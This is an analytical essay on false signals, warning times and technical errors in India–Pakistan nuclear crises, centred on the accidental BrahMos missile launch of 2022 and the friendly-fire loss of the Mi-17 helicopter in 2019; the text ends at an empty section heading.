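# New military technology, false signals and technical failure in India–Pakistan nuclear crises

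## How a false signal can matter between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have been rivals since 1947, when Britain divided its Indian empire between them. They have fought four wars (1947–48, 1965, 1971 and 1999), and all but the 1971 war were over Kashmir, a region that both countries claim. A heavily guarded ceasefire line, the Line of Control, separates the part of Kashmir that India controls from the part that Pakistan controls. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. In May 1998 both countries tested nuclear weapons, and every military crisis between them since then has carried some risk of nuclear war.

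Such a war could begin without a decision to start one, if a government acted on a false signal. A false signal is a sensor reading, report or message that indicates an attack or preparation that is not taking place, or misidentifies the type of one that is. Radars and satellites produced such signals throughout the Cold War. In South Asia, they can now also come from drones, missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, automated air defences and convincing fabricated video. Whether an error stays small depends partly on the machines and partly on misperception, a wrong belief about what the other side has done, can do or intends.

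Most of the evidence comes from three episodes:

- February 2019: a suicide bomber killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan. The next day Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot.
- 9 March 2022: in peacetime, India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by accident.
- 22 April to 10 May 2025: gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and from 7 May the two sides exchanged air, drone and missile attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May.

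Outsiders still cannot tell how dangerous some of these moments were. According to reports from 2019, Prime Minister Narendra Modi was considering a missile strike if Pakistan kept the pilot, but the nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis points out that accounts differ on whether he was considering six, nine or twelve missiles, or was bluffing. Modi has since insisted that the threat was real. Pakistani officials say that Imran Khan, then prime minister, would have answered any strike three times over. Pakistan released the pilot, so neither claim was tested.

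No clash on the scale of May 2025 appears to have followed by early December 2026, but smaller incidents have continued along the border. *Drone shot down over Akhnoor, along LoC* (Kandhari, 2026) reports that Indian troops shot down a suspected Pakistani drone near Akhnoor on 31 July 2026, and that Indian officials counted about a dozen drone incursions and infiltration attempts around Jammu from June. *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (IANS, 2026) reports that soldiers fired at suspicious movement in Poonch district on 16 November. Both accounts come only from the Indian side.

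### The two arsenals and who controls them

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. These outside estimates are based on public information about missiles, bases and nuclear material. They assign 104 of the Indian warheads to land-based missiles, 48 to aircraft and 12 to submarines, and count the other 26 as stored. Pakistan relies more on land-based missiles, with 126 warheads for them and 36 for aircraft, and has no submarine weapon in service yet.

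Pakistan stores its warheads separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Analysts long assumed that India did the same, though Kristensen and Korda think India may now occasionally send a few warheads to sea on a submarine. Both countries' strike aircraft and several of their missile types are dual-capable, meaning that they can carry, or an opponent believes they can carry, either nuclear or conventional warheads. A radar operator tracking one of these missiles cannot tell from its track whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional.

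India's government set out its nuclear policy in January 2003. India will not use nuclear weapons first, and it will answer a nuclear attack on its territory or its forces with massive retaliation. The policy leaves open a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. Only the Political Council of India's Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In August 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the future of the no-first-use pledge would depend on circumstances. His statement did not reassure Pakistani officials, who had never relied on the pledge.

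Pakistan has made no such promise. Its officials describe their policy as full-spectrum deterrence, which is meant to deter a conventional invasion as well as a nuclear attack. The weapons for this range from the Nasr battlefield missile, which can reach about 70 kilometres, to missiles that can cover most of India. India has the larger army and economy, and according to a policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, Pakistan regards India as the only threat to its existence and firmly believes that India has never accepted it as a sovereign state. The National Command Authority (NCA), which is chaired by the prime minister and includes senior ministers and military chiefs, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military organisation, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), serves the NCA and manages the arsenal. The army has a large influence, which grew in November 2025 when a constitutional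 amendment created the post of commander of a National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

### Minutes of warning

How long either government would have to check a warning depends first on geography. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, worked out the answer for ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel in the first minute or two and then coast to the target under gravity. Over distances this short the ground is nearly flat, and for a missile that climbs at the most economical angle, 45 degrees, their result reduces to

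t ≈ √(2d/g)

where t is the coasting time, d the distance and g the acceleration of gravity. For 600 kilometres that gives about 350 seconds. A minute of powered flight and another for the fall through the atmosphere bring the total to about eight minutes. Because the time grows with the square root of the distance, a short flight saves less time than one might guess: Sargodha to New Delhi is about 7 per cent of a typical American or Soviet missile's range, yet the flight takes roughly a quarter as long.

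| Launch site and target | Distance (km) | Flight time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sargodha (Pakistan) to New Delhi | 581 | 8 |
| Agra (India) to Lahore | 608 | 8 |
| Agra to Karachi | 1,128 | 10 |
| Sargodha to Mumbai | 1,470 | 11 |
| Near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 | 13 |

An attacker can shorten these times by using a missile with more power than the distance requires and firing it on a low, flat path, called a depressed trajectory. In a simulation by Mian and colleagues, a missile with roughly the range of Pakistan's Ghauri covered 611 kilometres in 312 seconds and never rose above 54 kilometres. Although the missiles have changed since 2003, the distances are still short. Lewis estimates that, on ordinary trajectories, a Pakistani Shaheen would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and India's newer Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six.

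The defender would not have the missile's whole flight time to respond. India had bought an Israeli missile-detection radar, the Green Pine, and Mian and colleagues considered the case of one at Ambala, north of Delhi. The curve of the Earth would hide a missile launched from Sargodha for about 87 seconds. The radar would then need to track it for about 20 seconds to show where it was heading, leaving about 200 seconds for everything else. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust would add half a minute to a minute of warning at most, because clouds block the heat until the missile has climbed above them. Neither country had such satellites at the time.

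During the Cold War, American officers had about 30 minutes to assess and respond to a warning of a missile attack. After a satellite detected a launch, ground staff took about 15 seconds to pass on the data. The commander of NORAD, the North American warning centre, then had three minutes to question the satellite's operators, rule out an equipment fault and ask intelligence analysts whether an attack was plausible at that moment. Radar might confirm or contradict the satellite a few minutes later, and the president would have about ten minutes to decide. If the same sequence began with the radar at Ambala detecting a missile on the flat trajectory, the three minutes of checks would end about half a minute before impact, and the prime minister would not yet have been told.

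American officers sometimes needed more than three minutes to dismiss a false alarm. In one case in 1980, they took eight minutes because NORAD had indications of an attack while ground-station operators reported none from their sensors. A missile fired from Sargodha would reach New Delhi in that time. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged a satellite report of five American missiles to be false, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few.

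Mian and colleagues conclude that South Asian leaders would have no time to consult, so any response to a warning would have to be predetermined and automatic. In a newspaper article the following year, *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) urged both governments to give up early-warning systems.

Their arithmetic is hard to fault, but three minutes matter this much only if a government plans to launch before the incoming missile lands. No public evidence shows that India or Pakistan plans to do so, and neither could launch stored warheads in three minutes anyway. A false signal is more likely to cause harm over hours. Suppose Pakistani officers wrongly conclude that an Indian attack is coming, move their missiles out of garrison and fit the warheads. If Indian satellites detected the movement, Indian commanders would correctly conclude that Pakistan was preparing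 its nuclear weapons, but they would have no way of knowing that a mistake had prompted it.

### Escalation on purpose, by misjudgement and by accident

Analysts sort escalation by what the side that crosses a threshold meant to do.

- Deliberate escalation is crossing a threshold on purpose. India did this in 2019 when it bombed Balakot, its first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971.
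- Inadvertent escalation is crossing a threshold that the other side sees but you did not. It would happen if India hit an airbase to stop conventional raids and Pakistani commanders took the strike for an attack on the nuclear weapons they associate with that base.
- Accidental escalation is crossing a threshold through error or malfunction, as when the Indian missile of March 2022 flew into Pakistan.

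The inadvertent kind is hard to guard against here because Pakistan keeps its nuclear thresholds vague. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the first head of the SPD, told visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. He did not say how large a part, or what would count as strangling the economy. The question has become less abstract since India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs the rivers that Pakistan's farms depend on. The Week's *‘Desperate diversion’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 India dismissed a threat by Pakistan's defence minister to go to war over water.

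Vague thresholds matter more when either side goes near them, and a 1965 argument by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder helps explain why they do. He argued that when two countries can each destroy the other, neither expects a small fight to turn nuclear, so both may feel freer to start one. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. Indian officials see militant attacks as an example, and accuse Pakistan of sponsoring them under the protection of its nuclear weapons. Pakistan denies this. By the same logic, India may have room to hit back. From 2004 Indian officers discussed a plan, Cold Start, for quick, shallow advances into Pakistan meant to stop short of provoking nuclear use.

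Pakistani strategists reject the idea that India has room to fight a limited war. Pakistan is narrow, and Lahore lies close to the border, so an advance that India considers shallow could threaten a city of millions. India would also decide what counted as "limited". These strategists argue that conceding that a limited war is possible would invite India to fight one whenever it chose. Full-spectrum deterrence is meant to prevent this by using weapons like the Nasr to threaten a nuclear response to even a small invasion. Indian critics reply that the threat is not believable, because India would retaliate massively if Pakistan carried it out.

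S. Paul Kapur, an American scholar of South Asia, argued in 2005 that the reverse of the paradox holds there. If small fights could not grow, the stronger side would win them. Provocation attracts the weaker side because the fear that a small fight might grow restrains the stronger side and brings in outside mediators.

Events have not settled whether India and Pakistan can fight below the nuclear threshold. India struck across the line in 2016, 2019 and 2025, and no nuclear weapon went off, which Indian strategists take as proof that there is room for limited fighting. Pakistani strategists note that each round was short and that Pakistan answered the air strikes of 2019 and 2025, which they take as proof that deterrence held. *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?* (Chaudhry, 2026), by a former Pakistani foreign secretary, describes the two countries as embroiled in "kinetic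 confrontations below a nuclear overhang". I think this means that some fighting does fit under the threshold, whatever the doctrine. The disagreement itself creates risk, because an Indian leader who believes there is room for a limited strike may order one that a Pakistani leader, who does not, reads as the start of something larger.

### From a technical event to a correction

An error that might lead to escalation passes through five stages: a technical event, the sensor reading or report, the other side's interpretation, the response, and the correction. It helps to separate them because one stage can fail while another works. In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a scientific rocket launched by Norway, but officers interpreted it as a possible attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin before they established that the rocket was harmless. Norway had announced the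 launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

New technology leads to more technical events because there are more devices that can fail. Any drone near the border, for example, can lose its radio link or stray. Locks that block an unauthorised launch make such events rarer, and a command that destroys a missile in flight makes them less harmful.

At the sensor, designers must choose how strong an echo has to be, relative to the background noise, before the radar reports a target. A low setting catches more missiles but also reports more false targets. Better equipment eases this trade-off but does not remove it. Mian and colleagues give a typical setting at which a radar detects 90 per cent of real targets and has about a one in ten million chance of mistaking noise for a target. The false-alarm figure excludes echoes from flocks of birds and odd weather. A second,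 independent sensor can expose the first one's error, but it also makes the system more complicated and harder to predict, and can give leaders too much confidence in it. Fabricated video also enters at this stage, as a report of an event that never happened.

Beliefs about the other side affect how an officer interprets a warning, and speed leaves less time to question them. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay on the 2022 and 2025 episodes, argues that fast missiles with ambiguous warheads are reducing the time for deliberate crisis management, although it finds nuclear deterrence itself intact. Decision-support systems, software that gathers data, ranks threats or suggests actions while a human decides, could help an officer by showing a warning beside the evidence against it. They could also make matters worse through automation bias, the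 tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems around the world is currently used mostly for supporting work such as maintenance and training, and not for targeting or crisis decisions.

Automation can speed up a response so much that nobody has time to question the warning. Mian and colleagues describe a particularly bad case in which one side fires interceptors at a missile that does not exist, and the other side sees them on radar and cannot easily distinguish them from a nuclear attack. Drones can instead reduce the risk of escalation. A commander can send one to look before shooting, and a government that loses one is under less pressure to retaliate because no pilot has died.

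Correcting a false signal means finding out what happened and convincing the other side. Satellite photographs, flight data and a working telephone line all help, but jamming or a cyberattack can cut the line, and a forged statement can discredit a true one. Trust matters at least as much as equipment, and *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found that it was low a year after the fighting of 2025. A correction also has to come in time. After an Indian missile landed in Pakistan on 9 March 2022, India took two days to say publicly that the launch had been an accident.

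## The Indian cruise missile fired by accident in March 2022

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Cruise missiles fly under engine power and can turn at points that their crews program before launch. This one killed nobody. Pakistan's military provided almost everything known about its flight, and India's provided almost everything known about the cause of the launch.

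### Seven minutes on 9 March

Pakistan's armed forces described the flight at a press conference the next day. The Federation of American Scientists used that briefing and other public evidence to work out a timeline in *Flying Under The Radar* (2022). At 18:43:43 Pakistani time, the Pakistan Air Force detected a fast object near Sirsa in Haryana, 104 kilometres inside India. The object flew south-west for 70 to 80 kilometres and then turned north-west. It crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near Mian Channu, a town in Pakistani Punjab, at 18:50:29.

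By these times, the missile was over Pakistan for 3 minutes and 44 seconds. Dawn (2022) reported the same figure from the briefing. (The Federation's text gives 3 minutes and 46 seconds, which contradicts its own timeline.) The missile covered 124 kilometres in that time.

Pakistani officers said that the missile flew at 40,000 feet and reached Mach 3, or three times the speed of sound. At that height Mach 3 is about 3,200 kilometres an hour, fast enough to cover 124 kilometres in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The missile took 3 minutes and 44 seconds, so it averaged about 2,000 kilometres an hour, a little under Mach 2. Both speeds can be right if the missile slowed as it came down. Air Vice Marshal Tariq Zia, who gave the technical part of the briefing, said that it "faded out" near Mian Channu.

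It is less clear where the flight began. Pakistan said the missile was launched near Sirsa, but Indian officials later said it was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also places the launch near Ambala. The Federation considers Ambala more likely because India has a BrahMos base there and no known BrahMos base at Sirsa. But the missile was on a mobile launcher, so it could have been launched away from its base.

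Accounts of the briefing also leave the launch site uncertain. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the missile was flying at Mach 1.3 when Pakistan detected it and climbed to 40,000 feet afterwards, which would suggest a launch close to Sirsa. Dawn reports that it was already at 40,000 feet and above Mach 2.5 when detected, which fits a launch farther away. If the missile did come from Ambala, it flew more than 400 kilometres, and Pakistan missed roughly the first four minutes of its flight. In that case, *The missile incident and Indian misinformation*, published by the Pakistani air-power think tank CASS, is wrong to say that the air force tracked the missile continuously from launch.

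The missile endangered people on airliners more than anyone else. The Friday Times reported in *Pakistan demands explanation from India over super sonic flying object* (2022) that, according to Zia, two air routes were active nearby, with aircraft flying between 35,000 and 42,000 feet. The missile passed close to airliners from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and India before it reached the border, and near the routes of three more flights after it crossed. India had not given pilots the warning that governments issue before a missile test.

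People on the ground did not know what had crashed, and the first reports that evening were of a trainer aircraft or a drone hitting a cold-storage building. The next day, Pakistani officers announced that it was an unarmed surface-to-surface missile, but they did not yet name the type.

### From "technical malfunction" to human error

In its first statement, on 11 March, India's defence ministry said that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a court of inquiry, as DW reported in *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

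India soon stopped blaming a malfunction for the launch. Indian officials told reporters in March that human error was to blame, and on 23 August the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. Kadidal (2022) noted the contrast with the March statement. The Federation of American Scientists had pointed out that India had a financial reason to prefer human error as the explanation. In January, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest defence export contract, and a defect in the missile would have hurt sales.

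The Air Force explained the cause more fully in the Delhi High Court, where one of the dismissed officers had sued. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, quotes much of the Air Force's reply. Indian media covered the reply in 2024 as a first admission, but Firstpost had already reported the central finding in 2023, in *IAF officer approaches Delhi High Court against defence ministry, Air Force Chief*.

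According to the Air Force, the missiles were on a mobile launcher due to move by road as part of an inspection. The convoy commander failed to make sure that the crew disconnected the combat connectors, which join each missile to a junction box, before the launcher moved. The combat crew knew that the connectors were still attached and "failed to intervene" to prevent the launcher's commander from launching a missile. The inquiry examined 16 witnesses and put the cost to the government at about 249 million rupees, or a little over $3 million.

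The connector left in place presumably allowed a launch command to reach the missile, but someone still had to give the command. Indian defence sources said in 2022 that a crew would have to get past mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes. Someone also appears to have loaded a route into the missile's guidance system for an exercise. NDTV (2023) reports that the launch happened during a simulation exercise, which would explain why a crew went through all these steps without meaning to fire. They may have been practising a launch on equipment that was still connected to a live missile, though the Air Force does not say this outright in the published parts of its reply.

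Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, the engineering officer who sued, disputes his share of the blame. He says that an air commodore and a squadron leader overrode the safety messages on the screen and ignored a conspicuous red warning about firing a live weapon. In a later filing, described in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), he adds that:

- the procedures did not make clear who should disconnect the missiles after a check of their condition;
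- the commanding officer changed the planned exercise from one missile to three and told the operations officer, but not Sharma;
- officers could become launcher commanders after only limited training.

The Air Force rejects Sharma's claim that he could not have prevented the launch. Each side has an interest in its version, since Sharma wants his job back and the Air Force would rather blame three people than its own rules. The Tribune reports that the Air Force changed all its procedures for handling missiles in April 2022, which gives some support to Sharma's complaint about the old ones. Neither version involves a technical malfunction. If Sharma is right about the warnings, the equipment correctly showed the operators that they were about to fire a live missile.

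Once the missile was in the air, nobody could have stopped it from the ground, because the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism.

### The officers' dismissal and the court case

The government dismissed Group Captain Saurabh Gupta, Wing Commander Sharma and Squadron Leader Pranjal Singh under the "President's pleasure" clause, which let it end their service without a trial. The Air Force had not used this power for 23 years. It told the court that a court martial was "inexpedient" because other countries wanted to know the practical details of the launch, and that the ordinary dismissal procedure would also have exposed secrets.

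Sharma's case came before the High Court in March 2023. In its first order in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2023), the court declined to suspend his dismissal and gave the government six weeks to reply. The government's lawyer argued that the accident had embarrassed India and "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation*.

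The two sides in the case had exchanged written claims by May 2024, when the Delhi High Court set a hearing for that November. In April 2025 the court noted that neither side had filed written submissions, and postponed the case to 4 September 2025. No later order or judgment appears to be public as of early December 2026, so no court has yet decided whether the Air Force or Sharma is right.

### Two days without an explanation

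India could have told Pakistan about the accident within minutes over the hotline between the two armies' Directors General of Military Operations, the officers who run day-to-day operations. According to Pakistani officials, India did not use it or any other military line that evening, and no Indian official appears to have said otherwise. The 2005 agreement on giving notice of missile tests did not apply, since it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles.

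Pakistan therefore made the incident public first. At the press conference on 10 March, its military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, asked India to explain what had happened. The foreign ministry called in India's senior diplomat in Islamabad to protest, and warned India to be "mindful of the unpleasant consequences" of such negligence. India admitted the launch the next day.

India's explanation did not satisfy Pakistan. On 12 March, Pakistan's foreign ministry asked how India guarded against accidental launches, why the missile had turned towards Pakistan, whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, and why India had not informed Pakistan at once. It also asked for a joint investigation. India investigated alone and has never published the full findings.

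India has not explained the delay either. Officers may have needed time to find out where the missile had come down, or ministers may have hoped that Pakistan would say nothing. In both cases, India could still have made a short call to Pakistan, even before it knew the cause, to say that a missile had been fired by accident and that no attack was under way.

Pakistan's forces acted before they had an explanation. The Federation, citing Indian press reports, says that Pakistan's air defence centre suspended all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and the air force put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, almost three days after India had called the launch an accident. Pakistani officers confirmed only that they had taken the necessary "tactical actions". If the reports are right, India's statement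 did little to calm the air force.

### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Several facts made restraint easier. The two countries were not in a crisis, and Pakistan saw one missile with nothing following it. The missile damaged some property but killed nobody, and Iftikhar said there was no sensitive installation at Mian Channu, Dawn reported. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, also stresses the calm period, the lack of military or civilian victims and the absence of a nuclear warhead.

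Pakistani officers knew during the flight that the countries were at peace and that there was only one missile. They could not have known from radar that it had no warhead, and would have learned this only after it crashed. Public sources disagree about whether a BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. The missile was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, so Pakistan had little chance to decide carefully whether to retaliate before it landed. Afterwards, Pakistan could examine the wreckage, and there were no deaths to retaliate for.

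No record of the discussions among Pakistan's leaders is public, so how they weighed these facts is conjecture. They may have guessed early on that the launch was a mistake, since a single missile aimed at nothing in particular makes little sense as an attack. They may also have seen that a protest would embarrass India more than a counterstrike would. Iftikhar's remarks fit this second possibility. He said the incident reflected badly on India's technology and procedures, and he dwelt on the danger to airliners.

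Pakistan did not shoot the missile down, and its officers said that their peacetime measures differ from those in war. The Federation suggests that the air force may not have tracked the missile accurately enough. Indian sources said that the flight path on Pakistan's published map was wrong, but they did not publish a better one. It is therefore not certain that Pakistan could have hit the missile and chose not to.

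### If one condition had been different

If the same missile had flown on the evening of 27 February 2019, with an Indian pilot in Pakistani custody and India reportedly considering a missile strike, Pakistani radar operators would have been watching for such an attack. By the air force's own account, its wartime rules would have applied. Officers might have taken an unarmed missile in a field for a warning shot or for a warhead that had failed to explode. Two days of Indian silence would have seemed to confirm that the launch was deliberate. Pakistan had also let it be known during that crisis that the National Command Authority was meeting, so its nuclear decision-makers would already have been involved. A conventional strike in return seems the most likely result. A nuclear strike would still have required further decisions, but the people making them would have believed that India had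 started a missile war.

An accident also occurred during the May 2025 crisis, according to India's former defence chief Anil Chauhan. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) quotes him as saying that an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target, hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by mistake.

Although India and Pakistan were at peace in March 2022, the missile was perhaps closer to hitting an airbase than it might seem. Indian sources said that it followed the path it would have taken in a war, and that "certain factors" had kept any target programmed into it out of danger. The Federation interprets this to mean that the crew had loaded the wartime turning points but no final target. If they had loaded an airbase as the target, even a missile without a warhead could have killed people there. Pakistan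 would also have found it much harder to believe that the launch was an accident, because a precise hit looks intentional. India would have had to explain itself within hours and probably show Pakistan some technical evidence. An apology might still have been enough, but Pakistan's government would have had to defend accepting one to the public and the army.

Several missiles would have looked more like an attack even before they landed. In 1983 Petrov judged a warning false partly because his screen showed so few missiles, and a single missile in 2022 allowed the same inference. Three flying together would have weakened it. Sharma says that the altered exercise involved three missiles, and the published court papers do not explain why only one was launched. Three conventional missiles could not have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal, so a nuclear response in peacetime would still have been very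 unlikely. But Pakistan might have put its missile units on alert as well as its airbases, and India would have had to work out why.

Of the three changes, the crisis seems the most dangerous, because it would have affected what officers expected before the missile appeared, what they were allowed to do about it, and whether they believed India afterwards. The other two changes are also more dangerous during a crisis.

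### Was the launch deliberate?

Some influential Pakistanis do not believe the launch was an accident. In an essay published by CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, the retired brigadier Zahir Kazmi reports that Khalid Kidwai, the first head of the SPD, called it a deliberate act to gauge Pakistan's responses. Kazmi, who is the SPD's arms control adviser, agrees that it was more than an accident. He argues mainly that the BrahMos has too many layers of safeguards, authorisations and checks for a crew to fire one by mistake. He also thinks India punished too few people and closed the matter too quickly. Another Pakistani writer, Atia Ali Kazmi, accuses the Indian Air Force of releasing selected information about the crew's conduct.

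The argument from safeguards is the best of these. It counts against the "technical malfunction" of India's first statement, because a fault in one component should not have been enough to launch the missile. But it shows only that people carried out the steps of a launch, not that they knew a missile would leave the launcher, still less that anyone in New Delhi had ordered them to fire at Pakistan. A practice launch with the connectors still joined would have taken the crew through the same safeguards.

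The missile may have turned towards Pakistan because the crew had loaded a wartime route, which it would have followed even if nobody meant to fire it. The turn is therefore not strong evidence that the launch was deliberate.

The court case is harder to explain if the launch was secretly ordered. Sharma had lost his career, so if he had been following orders, he had good reason to say so. Instead, he accuses his superiors of carelessness and, like the government, calls the launch an accident. The government told the court that the launch had embarrassed India and could have caused a war. It would be odd for India to order a launch to probe Pakistan's defences and then dismiss the officers who carried it out, leaving them free to sue.

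The launch would also have been a strange test. The missile flew at 40,000 feet, where it was easy to detect and was among airliners, some of them from Gulf states that India did not want to offend. Pakistan also got the wreckage. A planner who wanted to learn how well Pakistan could detect a real attack would have flown the missile low. This argument is not conclusive, because a planner who cared only about Pakistan's political reaction might have wanted the missile to be detected.

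The court record is also weaker than a trial would have made it, because the Air Force chose which of its findings to disclose and the judges have not ruled on them. The government avoided a court martial to protect secrets, and so gave up the best chance to have the evidence tested. Pakistani doubts about a closed inquiry are reasonable, but those who say that India fired on purpose have produced no order, witness or intercepted message. An accident explains the public evidence much better than a deliberate launch does.

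Even if the claim is wrong, it matters because Kidwai built the SPD and Zahir Kazmi now advises it. If others there share their view, an Indian officer who calls after another accident may have to persuade people who think India lied about the 2022 launch.

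## Mistaken identity in air defence, from the 2019 helicopter loss to automated networks

On the morning of 27 February 2019, Pakistani aircraft retaliated for the bombing of Balakot, and Indian fighters took off to intercept them. During the fight, a missile unit at Srinagar air base shot down an Indian Air Force Mi-17 transport helicopter that was returning to the base. This killed all six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground, Kifayat Hussain Ganie. The missile crew fired on purpose, whereas the 2022 BrahMos launch was apparently unintentional.

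The helicopter crashed within ten minutes of taking off, while the air battle was about 100 kilometres away, according to ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper*. Air traffic controllers had told its pilots to come back because of the fighting. A senior defence ministry official later said the controllers should have sent it somewhere safer, according to The Wire's *IAF Confirms Budgam Chopper Crash Was Caused by 'Friendly Fire'*.

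A court martial later established the times, which Thakur reported for The Tribune. At 10:10 the base's chief operations officer, Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, assigned the missile unit an approaching object 23 kilometres away as a target. A Spyder, a short-range Israeli-made missile, hit the object at 10:14.

### From radar echo to missile launch

Before firing, an air defence crew detects an object, tracks it, asks it to identify itself, classifies it and gets permission to shoot.

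The Srinagar base's radars detected a low-flying aircraft, according to unnamed sources cited in The Pioneer's *CO sacked, IAF officers face jail for copter crash*. Detection can easily fail in Kashmir, because mountains hide low aircraft and the ground also reflects radar signals.

A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, which shows where the object is, how high and fast it is flying, and where it is heading. The computer may merge two aircraft into one track. It may also lose an aircraft behind a ridge and start a new track when the aircraft reappears, without the old track's label. Public accounts do not say whether anyone at Srinagar followed the helicopter continuously from take-off, which would have been enough to identify it. The court martial did find Chowdhury guilty of failing to monitor the helicopter's position.

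The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically replies with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because friendly aircraft also fail to reply when their transponders are broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes.

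Rediff (2023), citing the Air Force's inquiry, reported that the Mi-17's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was switched off. Since July 2017, a standing order had required every aircraft flying north of 32 degrees latitude, an area that includes all of Kashmir, to keep its IFF on. The court martial found that Chowdhury, the officer who marked the helicopter as a target, had also let it depart without its IFF switched on, which left it unable to answer an IFF query.

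Officers classify an object by combining the IFF result with its speed, height and direction, and with anything air traffic control knows about it. When this evidence is thin, they have to rely more on what they expect to see. The helicopter was low, slow and silent, and flying towards a base that was expecting an attack. The Wire reports that the missile crew may have taken it for a Pakistani drone. Air traffic controllers at the same base knew about the helicopter because they had called it back. When The Pioneer wrote in 2019, it was still unclear whether anyone had asked them about the object on the radar. The inquiry found "vital gaps" in communication between ground staff and the helicopter's crew.

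The last step is permission to fire, which at Srinagar came from an officer called the terminal weapons director. Press reports cited by The Wire said investigators were trying to establish whether the director was in the control room at the time or gave the order over a hand-held radio. A regional control centre at Barnala, in Punjab, had reportedly not marked the helicopter as hostile. That did not confirm it was friendly, but it was a reason to check the helicopter's identity before firing.

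The missile took about 12 seconds to reach the helicopter, so nobody could have corrected the mistake after the launch. But four minutes passed between the order assigning the target and the hit, and a call to the control tower would have taken well under that. The delay was probably because the missile crew had to wait for the helicopter to come closer. Chinoy and Minhas (2026), in *Mission Sudarshan Chakra*, an Indian book on air defence, give the Spyder's maximum range as 15 kilometres.

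### Seven months without an admission

India's first official statements about the day's fighting left out the crash, according to Dawn's *Shooting down our own chopper 'big mistake', says new Indian Air Force* (2019). The Air Force set up a court of inquiry, and by the end of March newspapers were reporting that an Indian missile was the suspected cause, including The Express Tribune in *Indian air defence may have shot down IAF Mi-17 helicopter* (2019). The inquiry delivered its findings on 12 July. On 4 October the new air chief, Rakesh Kumar Singh Bhadauria, admitted that an Indian missile had hit the helicopter and called it a "big mistake". Answering a question in parliament that November, the Ministry of Defence described the loss in *Crash of Air Force Helicopter* (2019) as "mistaken fratricide" in a "war-like situation" that it said Pakistan's air force had created.

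The cause therefore went officially unacknowledged for a little over seven months. The inquiry accounts for the first four and a half months, but the Air Force then waited another 12 weeks. In April 2019 the defence analyst Ajai Shukla reported that politicians were pressing the Air Force to delay the inquiry's report while Modi's party campaigned for re-election on the Balakot strike. The Air Force denied this. Voting ended in May, so even if there was such pressure, the election cannot explain the wait from July to October.

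The silence did no visible harm during the crisis, because India does not appear to have accused Pakistan of shooting the helicopter down. It might easily have done so, since an air force that loses a helicopter during a battle will suspect the enemy first. If ministers had believed that Pakistan had killed six airmen as well as capturing a pilot, they would have had a stronger reason to order the missile strike they were reportedly considering.

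The Air Force removed the commander of the Srinagar base in 2019. On 10 April 2023 the court martial convicted Chowdhury on five of nine charges and recommended his dismissal. It acquitted Wing Commander Shyam Naithani, the senior air traffic control officer, on four charges and severely reprimanded him on a fifth. The Hindu reported that Chowdhury would stay in the service until the air chief confirmed the verdict. The Punjab and Haryana High Court had already barred the Air Force from carrying out the verdict while Chowdhury's challenge was pending. No later decision appears to be public as of early December 2026.

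Both men had tried earlier to stop the case in the Delhi High Court. They complained that the inquiry had no technical member from air traffic control and that the Air Force had kept them out of some of its hearings. In *Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury vs Union Of India And Ors*, Justice Menon (2020) refused to stop the case and left the complaints to a military tribunal, noting that both men had been able to cross-examine witnesses. The complaint about air traffic control seems fair, since the worst failure that morning was between the controllers and the missile crew.

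### India's automated networks

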